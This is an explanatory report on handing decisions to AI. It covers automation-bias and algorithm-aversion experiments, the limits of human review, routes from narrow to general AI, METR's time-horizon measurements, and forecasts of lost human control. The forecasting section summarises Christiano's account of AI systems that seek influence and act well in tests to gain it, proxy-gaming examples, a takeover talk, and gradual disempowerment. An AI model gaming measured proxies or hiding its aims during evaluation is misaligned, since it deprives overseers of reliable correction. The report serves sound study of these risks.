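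| Hiring software | Which applications a recruiter reads | Advice on paper, final for anyone left unread | None for the applicant | Usually never | Applicants | Bias audit in New York City, nothing in most places |
| Recommender | Which posts appear | Acts alone | None | Clicks in seconds, other effects in months or never | Viewers and authors | No approval, but risk assessments in the EU |
| Phalanx | Whether to fire | Supervision | About five seconds | Seconds | The crew and anyone behind the target | Realistic trials under Pentagon policy |
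| Maven | Which targets officers consider | Approval | Not public | Days or months | People at the target | No public pass mark |
| Rule drafting | Wording and reasons of a regulation | Approval | Weeks or months | Often years | Everyone the rule covers | None for the model |

People hand decisions to machines when the decisions must be made too quickly for a person or when there are too many of them. An incoming missile leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. A recruiter could judge any single application, but not 400 in a day. Circumstances usually set the time limit, but the workload is often somebody's choice, since an employer can hire more recruiters and a military can spread 1,000 strikes over a week. The claim that nobody has time to check is therefore more suspect in hiring, targeting and rule-writing than in missile defence.

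### How each field finds its mistakes

Aviation learns from failure better than the other fields. A crash is impossible to miss, independent investigators publish its causes, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type. The reports on the 737 MAX were specific enough for the FAA to demand exact changes to MCAS. Even so, it took two crashes to expose a bad assumption about how pilots would react.

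Driverless taxis have part of this system. Operators must report crashes, but a car that drives through a closed lane and hits nobody produces no crash report. Military investigations can be as thorough as civil ones but stay secret. Britain published its findings on the Tornado about a year after it was shot down, while the Pentagon had still not published its report on Minab more than seven months after the strike.

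An employer rarely learns anything about the people it rejected. It could learn more by interviewing a random sample of low-ranked applicants, but the sample would have to be fairly large. If it interviewed 20 and found none suitable, it could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of the rest were suitable. In the payroll example, that means about 50 of the 360 applicants whose applications nobody read could still be suitable. After 100 unsuccessful interviews the limit would fall to about 3%, or 11 people, but few employers would pay for 100 interviews that they expect to fail.

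Recommendation systems have the opposite problem. X finds out within seconds whether a viewer replied to a post, and it can test a new weight on millions of people. But researchers needed days or months of experiments with volunteers to measure the effect on people's attitudes. Fast feedback on the wrong quantity can do more harm than slow feedback, because engineers will keep adjusting the system to improve the number they have.

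Better measurement would settle only part of a policy argument, because crash data can't show how much to spend on preventing a death. A model that drafts the analysis can't be right or wrong about that amount in the way an altimeter can be about altitude.

The person who checks a decision also has more at stake in some fields than in others. An airline pilot who misses the autopilot's mistake may die as a result. A recruiter who rejects the wrong applicant, an officer who approves a strike on the wrong building, and an official who signs a bad rule normally face no immediate consequences and may never learn of the mistake.

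### Experiments on following bad advice

In five of the eleven cases (collision avoidance, SMART, hiring, Maven and rule drafting), the main safeguard is a person who can reject the system's output. Psychologists were studying how well people perform this role long before language models existed.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error. If staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, they made an omission error. The review found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training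 nor instructions can prevent it. It explains the bias mainly in terms of attention, because people doing several tasks at once tend to stop watching the one a machine is handling.

One of the largest experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested and trained or still in training.

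Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted their first answer in only about half of those rounds, so they followed the advice in nearly half of the disagreements. They had no way of knowing that it was no more accurate than chance, and many had done little better themselves in practice.

Horowitz and Kahn focused on how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People seem to become more trusting of AI with a little knowledge and more selective with a lot. But these rates combine switches to right and wrong answers, so a lower rate doesn't by itself mean better judgement. People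 also switched less if they had done well in practice. They followed human analysts most when the source was well tested, but preferred the AI when the source was still in training.

Members of the public who identify aircraft in an online survey have no stake in the answer. Much of the research on automation bias has this weakness. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

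Experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands support the same conclusion. Researchers gave 605 people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction had no more influence on participants who were told it came from an algorithm than on those told it came from a human expert. A second experiment with 904 people confirmed this, but participants were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a human or an algorithm. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and the ethnic pattern did not recur. They suggested that a recent scandal over the use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made officials more cautious.

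These experiments compare trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so an official who believed both too readily would appear unbiased. The second experiment also shows that a reviewer can make a fair system's results unfair by accepting accurate advice about one group and doubting it about another.

### Newer experiments with language models

A chatbot can give fluent arguments for its answer, which may make its mistakes harder to notice than a wrong number on a display. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's answer without thinking it through "cognitive surrender". They gave participants reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let some participants consult a chatbot, which was secretly set to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others.

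Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The gap of about 13 points is a measure of how well people could tell good advice from bad.

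PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on each answer raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. This fits the weaker results among experts doing their own jobs and qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism. The finding is less encouraging for hiring, targeting and rule-writing, because the people who approve those decisions seldom get quick feedback.

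Professional knowledge doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Accuracy averaged 84.9% for doctors who received the normal recommendations and 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 28 points lower.

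No group in the trial worked without AI, so that drop may reflect partly the loss of useful help and partly the effect of misleading advice. Explaining the AI's advice may not keep it from misleading people. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several medical trials, cites one by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation.

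### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. When the advice comes from software, researchers call this algorithm aversion. The Tupolev crew over Überlingen made a similar mistake by obeying the controller instead of TCAS.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily. Showing reviewers every mistake the software makes should keep them alert, but it may also persuade them to stop using it even when it performs better than they do.

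In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test gave managers a recommendation on each applicant, which they could override. Managers who overrode more recommendations hired employees who left sooner. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, but if the managers had been using valuable private information, their exceptions should have led to longer stays.

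A randomised trial of 50 doctors had a similar result with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a median score of 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. Access to GPT-4 made little difference to the doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers wrote the model's prompts carefully, and each written case already contained the facts that a doctor would normally have to get from the patient.

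Results have improved since, at least for doctors who use the model. *AI Consilium* describes a second trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI assistance improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the doctor's own opinion. Doctors using the model did not clearly beat the model alone in either trial.

### A reviewer with 600 recommendations

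Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject 600 recommendations in a five-hour shift. She has 30 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Suppose also that 30 of the 600 are wrong.

If she behaves like the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment, she will reject about 6 of the 30 wrong recommendations and 42 of the 570 right ones, or seven good recommendations for every bad one. She will approve the other 24 wrong ones, so her review will cut the error rate among approved recommendations from 5% to about 4.3%. If a bonus and feedback raised her detection rate to 42%, she would catch about 13 errors and miss 17.

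These numbers are only an illustration, since a trained reviewer might do better than volunteers solving puzzles, but they show a problem with judging reviewers by their rejection rate. This reviewer rejects 8% of the recommendations, which her manager could mistake for healthy independence, although most of her rejections are mistakes. Inserting known errors among the recommendations would give a much better idea of her performance.

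It is less clear that the 30 seconds would make her more trusting. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect depends on the task. PsyPost reports that time limits lowered accuracy in Shaw and Nave's research and that people still relied heavily on the chatbot. But 30 seconds may simply be too short to check anything. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can complete 60 in her shift, and a random 60 would include only about 3 of the 30 errors. Checking all 600 would take ten reviewers.

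The software could send her the 60 recommendations it rates least certain. This would help if its errors were concentrated among them, but it can also give a completely certain rating to a recommendation based on an outdated database entry, like the one for the school at Minab.

The design of the form also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work and when they viewed AI more favourably. HUD's instructions created the same kind of obstacle by requiring written reasons only from staff who wanted to keep a regulation. Requiring a reason for either decision would have made the review more even-handed.

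An approval step keeps a decision with a person only if that person would sometimes decide differently, and for good reasons. The five cases vary a great deal by this standard:

- An air traffic manager probably has time to reject a SMART suggestion, but may lack information about weather in another region.
- A recruiter exercises no judgement over the applications she never opens.
- Rule-writers usually have months to think, although the Department of Transportation's 30-day target would remove most of that time.
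- Officers using Maven may have had enough time or far too little, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would settle it.
- A pilot has almost no time to question a collision warning, but normally should not question it anyway.

### Which roles have grown and which have shrunk

A system's role can grow when it operates in a wider range of conditions, takes on more tasks, becomes harder for people to veto or is moved to a general-purpose model. In the table, "no sign" means only that no public evidence has appeared in the cases described.

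| Field | Wider conditions | More tasks | Weaker human veto | General-purpose model | Cut back or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Documented: Autoland in more than 15 models | Documented: from holding a path to choosing an airport | No sign | No sign | MCAS, limited in 2020 |
| Air traffic | Documented: SMART, nationwide. Planned: ACAS X for helicopters | Planned: SMART to make room for more flights | No sign | No sign | No sign |
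| Traffic signals | Documented: Green Light, from 12 cities to 18 | Documented: Surtrac, for pedestrians, cyclists and buses | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Driverless taxis | Documented: Waymo, in 15 metropolitan areas | Little change | Documented: no driver on board | Partly documented: a Gemini-based model trained on driving | Waymo's freeway rides, stopped after California banned them |
| Hiring | No reliable count | Documented: from ranking CVs to interviewing | Alleged in *Mobley* | Documented: language models that compare CVs with job descriptions | Amazon's tool, abandoned by 2017 |
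| Recommendation | Little change | Documented: OneRec both retrieves and ranks | No approval to lose | Planned: Grok to read every post on X | Feeds without profiling, as an option in the EU |
| Weapons | Documented: learned pilots, from simulation to a real jet | Documented: Maven, from detecting objects to queueing targets | Predicted for drone swarms | Reported by unnamed sources: Claude in the Iran war | Google left Maven, but the project continued |
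| Policy | Planned: tracking the effects of all Emirati laws | Documented: sorting comments and reviewing rules. Planned: most drafting at the Department of Transportation | Planned: contract decisions in Albania | Documented: Gemini in SweetREX | Grant cuts based on ChatGPT, which a court found unconstitutional |

The best evidence is for wider operating conditions, partly because companies and agencies like to announce them. A new city or aircraft model comes with a date, a press release and often a permit. If reviewers stopped reading carefully, there would be no announcement, and the figures that would reveal it, such as rejection rates and time per case, are missing for both SMART and Maven. "No sign" of a weaker veto is therefore poor evidence that people still use it.

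Waymo is the clearest case of removing the human veto. The company took drivers out of its cars openly, one area at a time, and has since published crash data that outsiders can compare with other sources. In hiring, the plaintiffs in *Mobley* are still trying to establish in court whether anyone looked at their applications.

The evidence is thinnest for government, where officials have promised the most. Neither Albania's government nor the US Department of Transportation has published a list of decisions or regulations that its software shaped.

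Wolfe, Choe and Kidd (2025) argue in *The Architecture of AI Transformation* that organisations tend to drift towards a smaller human role even when they mean to support their staff. In their example, a customer service chatbot starts by drafting replies for employees, then handles whole categories of questions alone, and finally replaces a tier of the workforce. Each step saves money, so the organisation can reach this result without anyone deciding on it. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. Maven's progress from labelling drone video to proposing targets looks similar, but officers still approve the strikes. Autoland does not fit the pattern because its makers designed it from the start to work without a pilot.

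Some systems' roles have also shrunk, usually after a visible failure and because an outside authority had the power to act. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX, California's DMV stopped Waymo's freeway driving, and a federal court ruled against the grant cuts after seeing the saved prompts. Members of Congress who asked the FAA to pause SMART could not cite an accident or stop the system on their own, and the agency expanded it a month later. Amazon is an exception. It abandoned its recruiting tool without being ordered to, but it could do so only because its engineers had looked for bias and found it.

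## Technical routes from narrow tasks to general capability

General capability has come to these fields mostly from outside, and no autopilot, traffic signal or collision-avoidance table has grown into a general system. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of text and code without these jobs in mind, and agencies and suppliers later applied the models to them, as HUD did with Gemini.

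Narrow systems contribute money and data to work on general capability, and a few have themselves become broader. For example, some recommenders now combine retrieval and ranking in one model, although they still only make recommendations.

Engineers have four main ways to get from one task to many. They can train a single network on all the tasks, replace a special-purpose component with a general-purpose model, let a general agent call narrow tools, or combine narrow services until they cover most work. One product may use several of these at once.

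### Training one network on many tasks

*A Generalist Agent*, published in 2022 by Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a network called Gato. Gato turned text, images, button presses and the joint movements of a robot arm into one kind of sequence, and learned to predict what came next in recordings of 604 tasks. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them. It used the same 1.2 billion weights to play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks.

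This breadth made Gato weaker at Atari games. It matched or beat the average human at 23 of them, while a network of about the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44.

Tasks can interfere with each other when one network is trained on all of them. Suppose a network has a single adjustable weight. Task A works best when the weight is 2 and task B when it is 4, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. Training on both tasks puts the weight at 3, with an error of 1 on each, whereas two separate networks would have no error. But if both tasks work best near 3, each benefits from the other's data, and ten thousand examples of one task can improve performance on another that has only ten. Conflicts cause less error in a larger network because it can use different weights for different tasks.

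Google researchers saw both effects in 2019 when they trained one network to translate 103 languages. Translation improved for languages with little data and got worse for those with plenty, though a bigger network recovered much of the loss.

Robot models have followed the same pattern. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. A small network trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than a laboratory's own method when the laboratory had little data. The small network offered no advantage when the laboratory had a lot of data, and only a much larger one did better.

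DeepMind's RT-2, also from 2023, started from a model trained on web images and text. It succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, partly because it could recognise objects that never appeared in the robot data, but it learned no new movements from the web. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of its training showed mobile robots doing housework. These results suggest that knowledge of what objects are transfers more easily than skill in handling them.

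### Replacing a special-purpose component

The bank could replace its loan model with TabPFN, a more general model for data in tables, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). They trained it on millions of artificial tables so that it could take a new table of past cases and predict a missing outcome within seconds. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat specialised methods even when those had been tuned for four hours. However, TabPFN works only on tables, so it could not process the plumber's covering letter.

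In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got GPT-4 to answer 90.2% of a set of medical exam questions correctly. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. Without retraining GPT-4, Nori's team showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and chose the most common answer from several attempts.

Somebody had to design that procedure, which is part of the work of adapting a general model. Kriuk writes that "the human has been moved, not removed". He also objects that a large language model can't change its own structure, so it stays a language model even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem. This objection is weaker now that models can write a decision tree in code and run it.

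Adapting a model to one task can also make it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When a supplier updates a general model, its behaviour may change in every task that depends on it.

It is less clear how far the latest gains transfer between kinds of work. Reinforcement learning has helped most in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It includes tasks that depend more on judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving.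 METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those from a year earlier clearly below it.

### Letting an agent call narrow tools

An agent can use other tools for some steps of a task. To assess the plumber's application, a bank's agent might read the payslips, send the figures to the existing default model and use a calculator to work out the repayments. The default model gains no new abilities, but the agent's skill in choosing tools, filling in their inputs and reading their results transfers to other tasks.

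Timo Schick and colleagues showed in *Toolformer* (2023) how a model can learn to use tools from a handful of human examples per tool. Their model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept only the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. They then trained the model on these. With a calculator, it solved 40% of one set of arithmetic problems, while GPT-3, about 26 times larger but without a calculator, solved 14%.

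Tools don't overwrite each other's weights, but an agent can misuse a good tool. For example, a model built to predict loan defaults among salaried borrowers will also return a risk estimate for a self-employed plumber, and the agent has to recognise that the estimate may be worthless.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long task, so the ability to recover from them is very valuable. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right and can't recover from an error will complete only 67% of 20-step tasks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that agents can do mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

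OpenAI has reported how often coding agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. The rates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 72% for answering technical questions, but only 29% for building training environments and 25% for work on code that runs finished models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An employer that tested such an agent only on monitoring would greatly overestimate how well it does the last two kinds of task.

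### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Many narrow services might cover most work between them without any general agent in charge. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave the fullest account of this idea, which he called comprehensive AI services. He was objecting to the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single rational agent with goals of its own, an image that came from idealised models of human decision-makers. He started instead with how people develop AI systems and what they use them for:

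1. AI systems are useful because they perform tasks. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on a discussion forum, defines a service in Drexler's sense by its limits: it delivers a bounded result with a bounded amount of time and resources.
2. AI research also consists of tasks, such as preparing data, designing a model and testing it. Developers can automate these one by one.
3. Each improvement speeds up the next. The improvement takes place across many tools and laboratories, so no system needs to rewrite itself.
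4. Eventually one of the services is developing new services. If nothing available can do a task, this service builds something that can.

The collection as a whole is then general, although no single part has to be. Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, stresses that the collection could surpass human abilities before anyone built a single agent that did.

Drexler accepted that some services could be complex or require broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, might need to draw on facts about the world to translate well, but translation would still be its only task. He also distinguished the ability to learn from competence at a task, since developers can train a system extensively and then deploy a version with a fixed job.

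He expected people to keep control of the most important decisions. He thought competition gives organisations good reason to automate fast tactical choices, but little reason to hand over strategy, where quality matters more than speed. People could guide and monitor AI research without approving every step. Missile defence fits this view well, but the hurried use of AI in targeting and rule-writing fits it less well.

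Drexler acknowledged that AI services posed serious risks. They could help criminals, create addictive products or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He also thought researchers needed to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

Developers can improve or replace one service without disturbing the others, but separate services share little knowledge unless they are designed to. Problems tend to arise where services connect. If one service calculates the plumber's risk of default over a year and the next uses that figure as the risk over the whole loan, the bank will set the wrong interest rate even though both services work as designed.

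### Whether integrated agents will win

The main objection to Drexler's account is that an integrated agent will outperform a collection of tools. Gwern Branwen made this argument earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to act on its advice, and it can decide for itself what to look up or try next. It also keeps track of the whole project, whereas services pass each other summaries that may leave out something important. Some customers will want an open-ended agent anyway. A person who wants more money, for instance, may prefer telling one agent to earn it over using a hundred bounded services.

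Drexler replies that agents offer no compelling advantage, because whatever people want from them is also a service. Developers can combine focused skills into broad ones, and pressure to perform well tends to make systems more specialised. Separate services can also compete and check each other's work, which is harder inside a single agent.

A second objection is that since 2019 developers have trained a few very large models and adapted them to thousands of uses, whereas Drexler's account suggested to many readers that they would train a separate model for each task. His definition can accommodate this, because a language model that reads one contract within a fixed budget performs a bounded service. But the companies that control these few models matter much more than they would in a market of independent specialists.

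The work of OpenAI's research staff offers some evidence for both sides. iXBT reports that by mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of them were running at least four coding agents at once. AI research is therefore becoming more automated, with many agents working on separate tasks, as Drexler predicted. But these agents are general-purpose rather than specialised research tools. The researchers said people still supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although one doubted that this would last.

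In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median researcher gave even odds that AI systems would together be able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and that a single system would be able to do so within 32.5 years. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years. The estimate for multiple systems could hardly have been later than the estimate for a single system, since one system able to do all those tasks would also count as AI doing them. The equal medians at 99% may mean that many respondents thought the last tasks would require a general system.

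The better design probably depends on the work. Bounded services suit jobs that are easy to specify and check, such as reading payslips. An integrated agent has a bigger advantage in a project that lasts for weeks and keeps changing, because every handover loses some context.

### When a general model pays for itself

Cost also affects the choice. Suppose a general model costs F to build and a to adapt to each task, while a special-purpose system costs c per task. For n tasks, the general model is cheaper when:

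F + a × n < c × n, or n > F / (c − a)

If F is $100 million, a is $0.5 million and c is $2 million, the general model becomes cheaper at 67 tasks, when it costs $133.5 million compared with $134 million for 67 special systems. With 200 tasks it would cost half as much, $200 million against $400 million.

The result is very sensitive to the adaptation cost, a. If testing and prompt design raised it to $1.5 million, the model would need 200 tasks to break even. At $2 million, it would never break even.

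This calculation leaves out several things:

- **Running costs.** If the general model costs one cent more per decision and a task involves 50 million decisions a year, the extra cost is $500,000 a year. That cancels the $1.5 million saved on the task within three years.
- **Mistakes.** One additional error per 10,000 decisions would mean 5,000 more errors a year. At $500 each, they would cost $2.5 million.
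- **Who pays F.** A bank that rents a model pays a small part of the building cost through its fees, so it may save money on its first task. The developer has to recover F from all its customers, and may have to spend it again when a competitor releases a better model.
- **Shared faults.** A flaw in one model could affect all 67 tasks at once.
- **Cheaper special systems.** If coding agents cut c to $1 million, the break-even point rises to 200 tasks. General models can therefore strengthen the case for narrow software by making it cheaper to write.

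The sum also assumes that the general model does each job well enough, which is often the hardest condition to meet.

### How METR measures task length

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons refer to the time a person would take, and the model itself is usually much faster.

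METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do well over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model six times on each. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length, and finds the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 4 hours, a rounded figure that may be a little high. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

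The figures are uncertain even below 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that an earlier model's estimate of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had estimated rather than measured how long people would need for some of them. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

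METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons across these fields.

Real work is harder for AI agents than METR's main test. In November 2026 OpenAI said its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The company cautioned that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Even after a generous adjustment for unclear instructions, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI. The figure for Google is about 9 minutes. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

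Part of that gap comes from measuring task times with testers who are new to each task, as METR does. An expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the benchmarks would still overstate real horizons three- or fourfold.

### Task horizons and flight software

Flight software has to meet a far stricter standard, since a catastrophic failure may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The two standards measure different things:

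| | METR's horizon | Airliner standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Chance of completing a whole task | Failures per flight hour |
| Figure | 50% at 16 hours or more, 80% at about 4 hours | About one in a billion |
| What counts as failure | Any result that doesn't pass | Only an event likely to destroy the aircraft or kill many people |
| Evidence | About 1,000 runs | Analysis of faults and backups, hardware data and strict development rules |

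A model's success rate on METR's tasks is not directly comparable to an autopilot's failure rate, so an 80% success rate does not mean that the model is 200 million times less reliable. A failed coding task usually wastes some time, and most software faults on an aircraft are not catastrophic either. METR also chooses tasks to find the limit of what a model can do, whereas an autopilot repeats a task its engineers designed it for.

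Nor can anyone extend METR's curve to the aviation standard. A simple curve that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 4 hours is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t / 16)

Here t is the task's length in hours. The curve predicts 94% success on one-hour tasks and 99% on tasks of just under 10 minutes. At a failure rate of one in a billion, the predicted task length is 58 millionths of a second of human work, which is meaningless. METR doesn't publish even a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

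Aircraft designers reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. METR gave GPT-5 tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running three copies and taking a majority vote could help on the tasks with mixed results, but not on the ones the model always fails.

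IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would imply about 91% accuracy per attempt. But the result would be the same if the model always got those questions right and the rest wrong, in which case repeating the test would gain nothing.

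For now, general models fit best where people or software can check the result before it is used. In aviation, they could help engineers write and test a conventional flight program. The finished program would still be narrow, and the engineers would have to trace and test it under the same rules as code written by people.

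## Forecasts of how far decisions will pass to AI

Most forecasters expect machines to make more decisions than they do now. They disagree about how quickly this will happen and whether people will be able to take the decisions back.

### Christiano on goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks people could lose influence because machines are so good at reaching targets. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the limits of trial and error. A political campaign can test thousands of messages and keep whichever wins the most support. It can't use the same method to find out whether its candidate would help create the society a voter wants, because nobody can score that result quickly. His argument then runs as follows:

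1. Machine learning is best at goals with quick, measurable results, so it will advance those goals faster than others.
2. Organisations will rely on proxies, such as profit for value to customers or reported crime for public safety.
3. Proxies work at first but drift away from the real aim as machines search harder for ways to improve them.
4. People will correct the proxies for a while. Eventually the systems will become too complex for human reasoning, and machines with measurable goals of their own will do the correcting.
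5. Human intentions will then matter less and less, perhaps without any moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Suppose a police force has 100 hours of officers' time. An hour on patrol prevents one crime and removes one report. An hour spent making complaints harder to file removes three reports and prevents no crime. Software told to minimise reports will put all 100 hours into obstructing complaints, and reports will fall by 300 while crime stays the same. The target does harm only when the software can obstruct complaints as well as schedule patrols.

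Christiano also describes a more violent failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well in tests because doing so gains them more influence. A war or natural disaster could then set off more failures at once than people could recover from. He does not know how often training would produce such systems. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely danger was a world in which very few people understand the most important domains.

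Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer this kind of argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations try out a system in minor roles before giving it major ones, and would shut down a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible". This reply works well for proxies that fail early and visibly, but less well for the police software, whose figures would look excellent in every trial.

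*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, presents a mathematical model in which a machine that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy for what people want can eventually do unlimited harm. In the model, people can get better results by updating the proxy as they go, so the outcome depends on whether they notice what the proxy leaves out and correct it in time.

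Among the established uses of AI, recommendation is the best test of Christiano's argument. Twitter's algorithm promoted political tweets that users said they wanted less, and X has since reduced the weight its algorithm gives to replies. People can therefore still correct a proxy for what users want, but this correction took years and outsiders can't easily check how well it worked. The argument applies much less to autopilots, because the altitude an autopilot measures is also what the pilot cares about.

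### Kulveit and colleagues on institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if AI improves slowly and no system ever tries to seize power. In the paper's account, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.

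That dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US output for over a century. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to provide schools and rights. If AI did the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken even if no law changed. Culture has a similar safeguard, since customs that ruin the communities practising them tend to die out. An idea that spreads mainly among machines could persist without healthy human communities.

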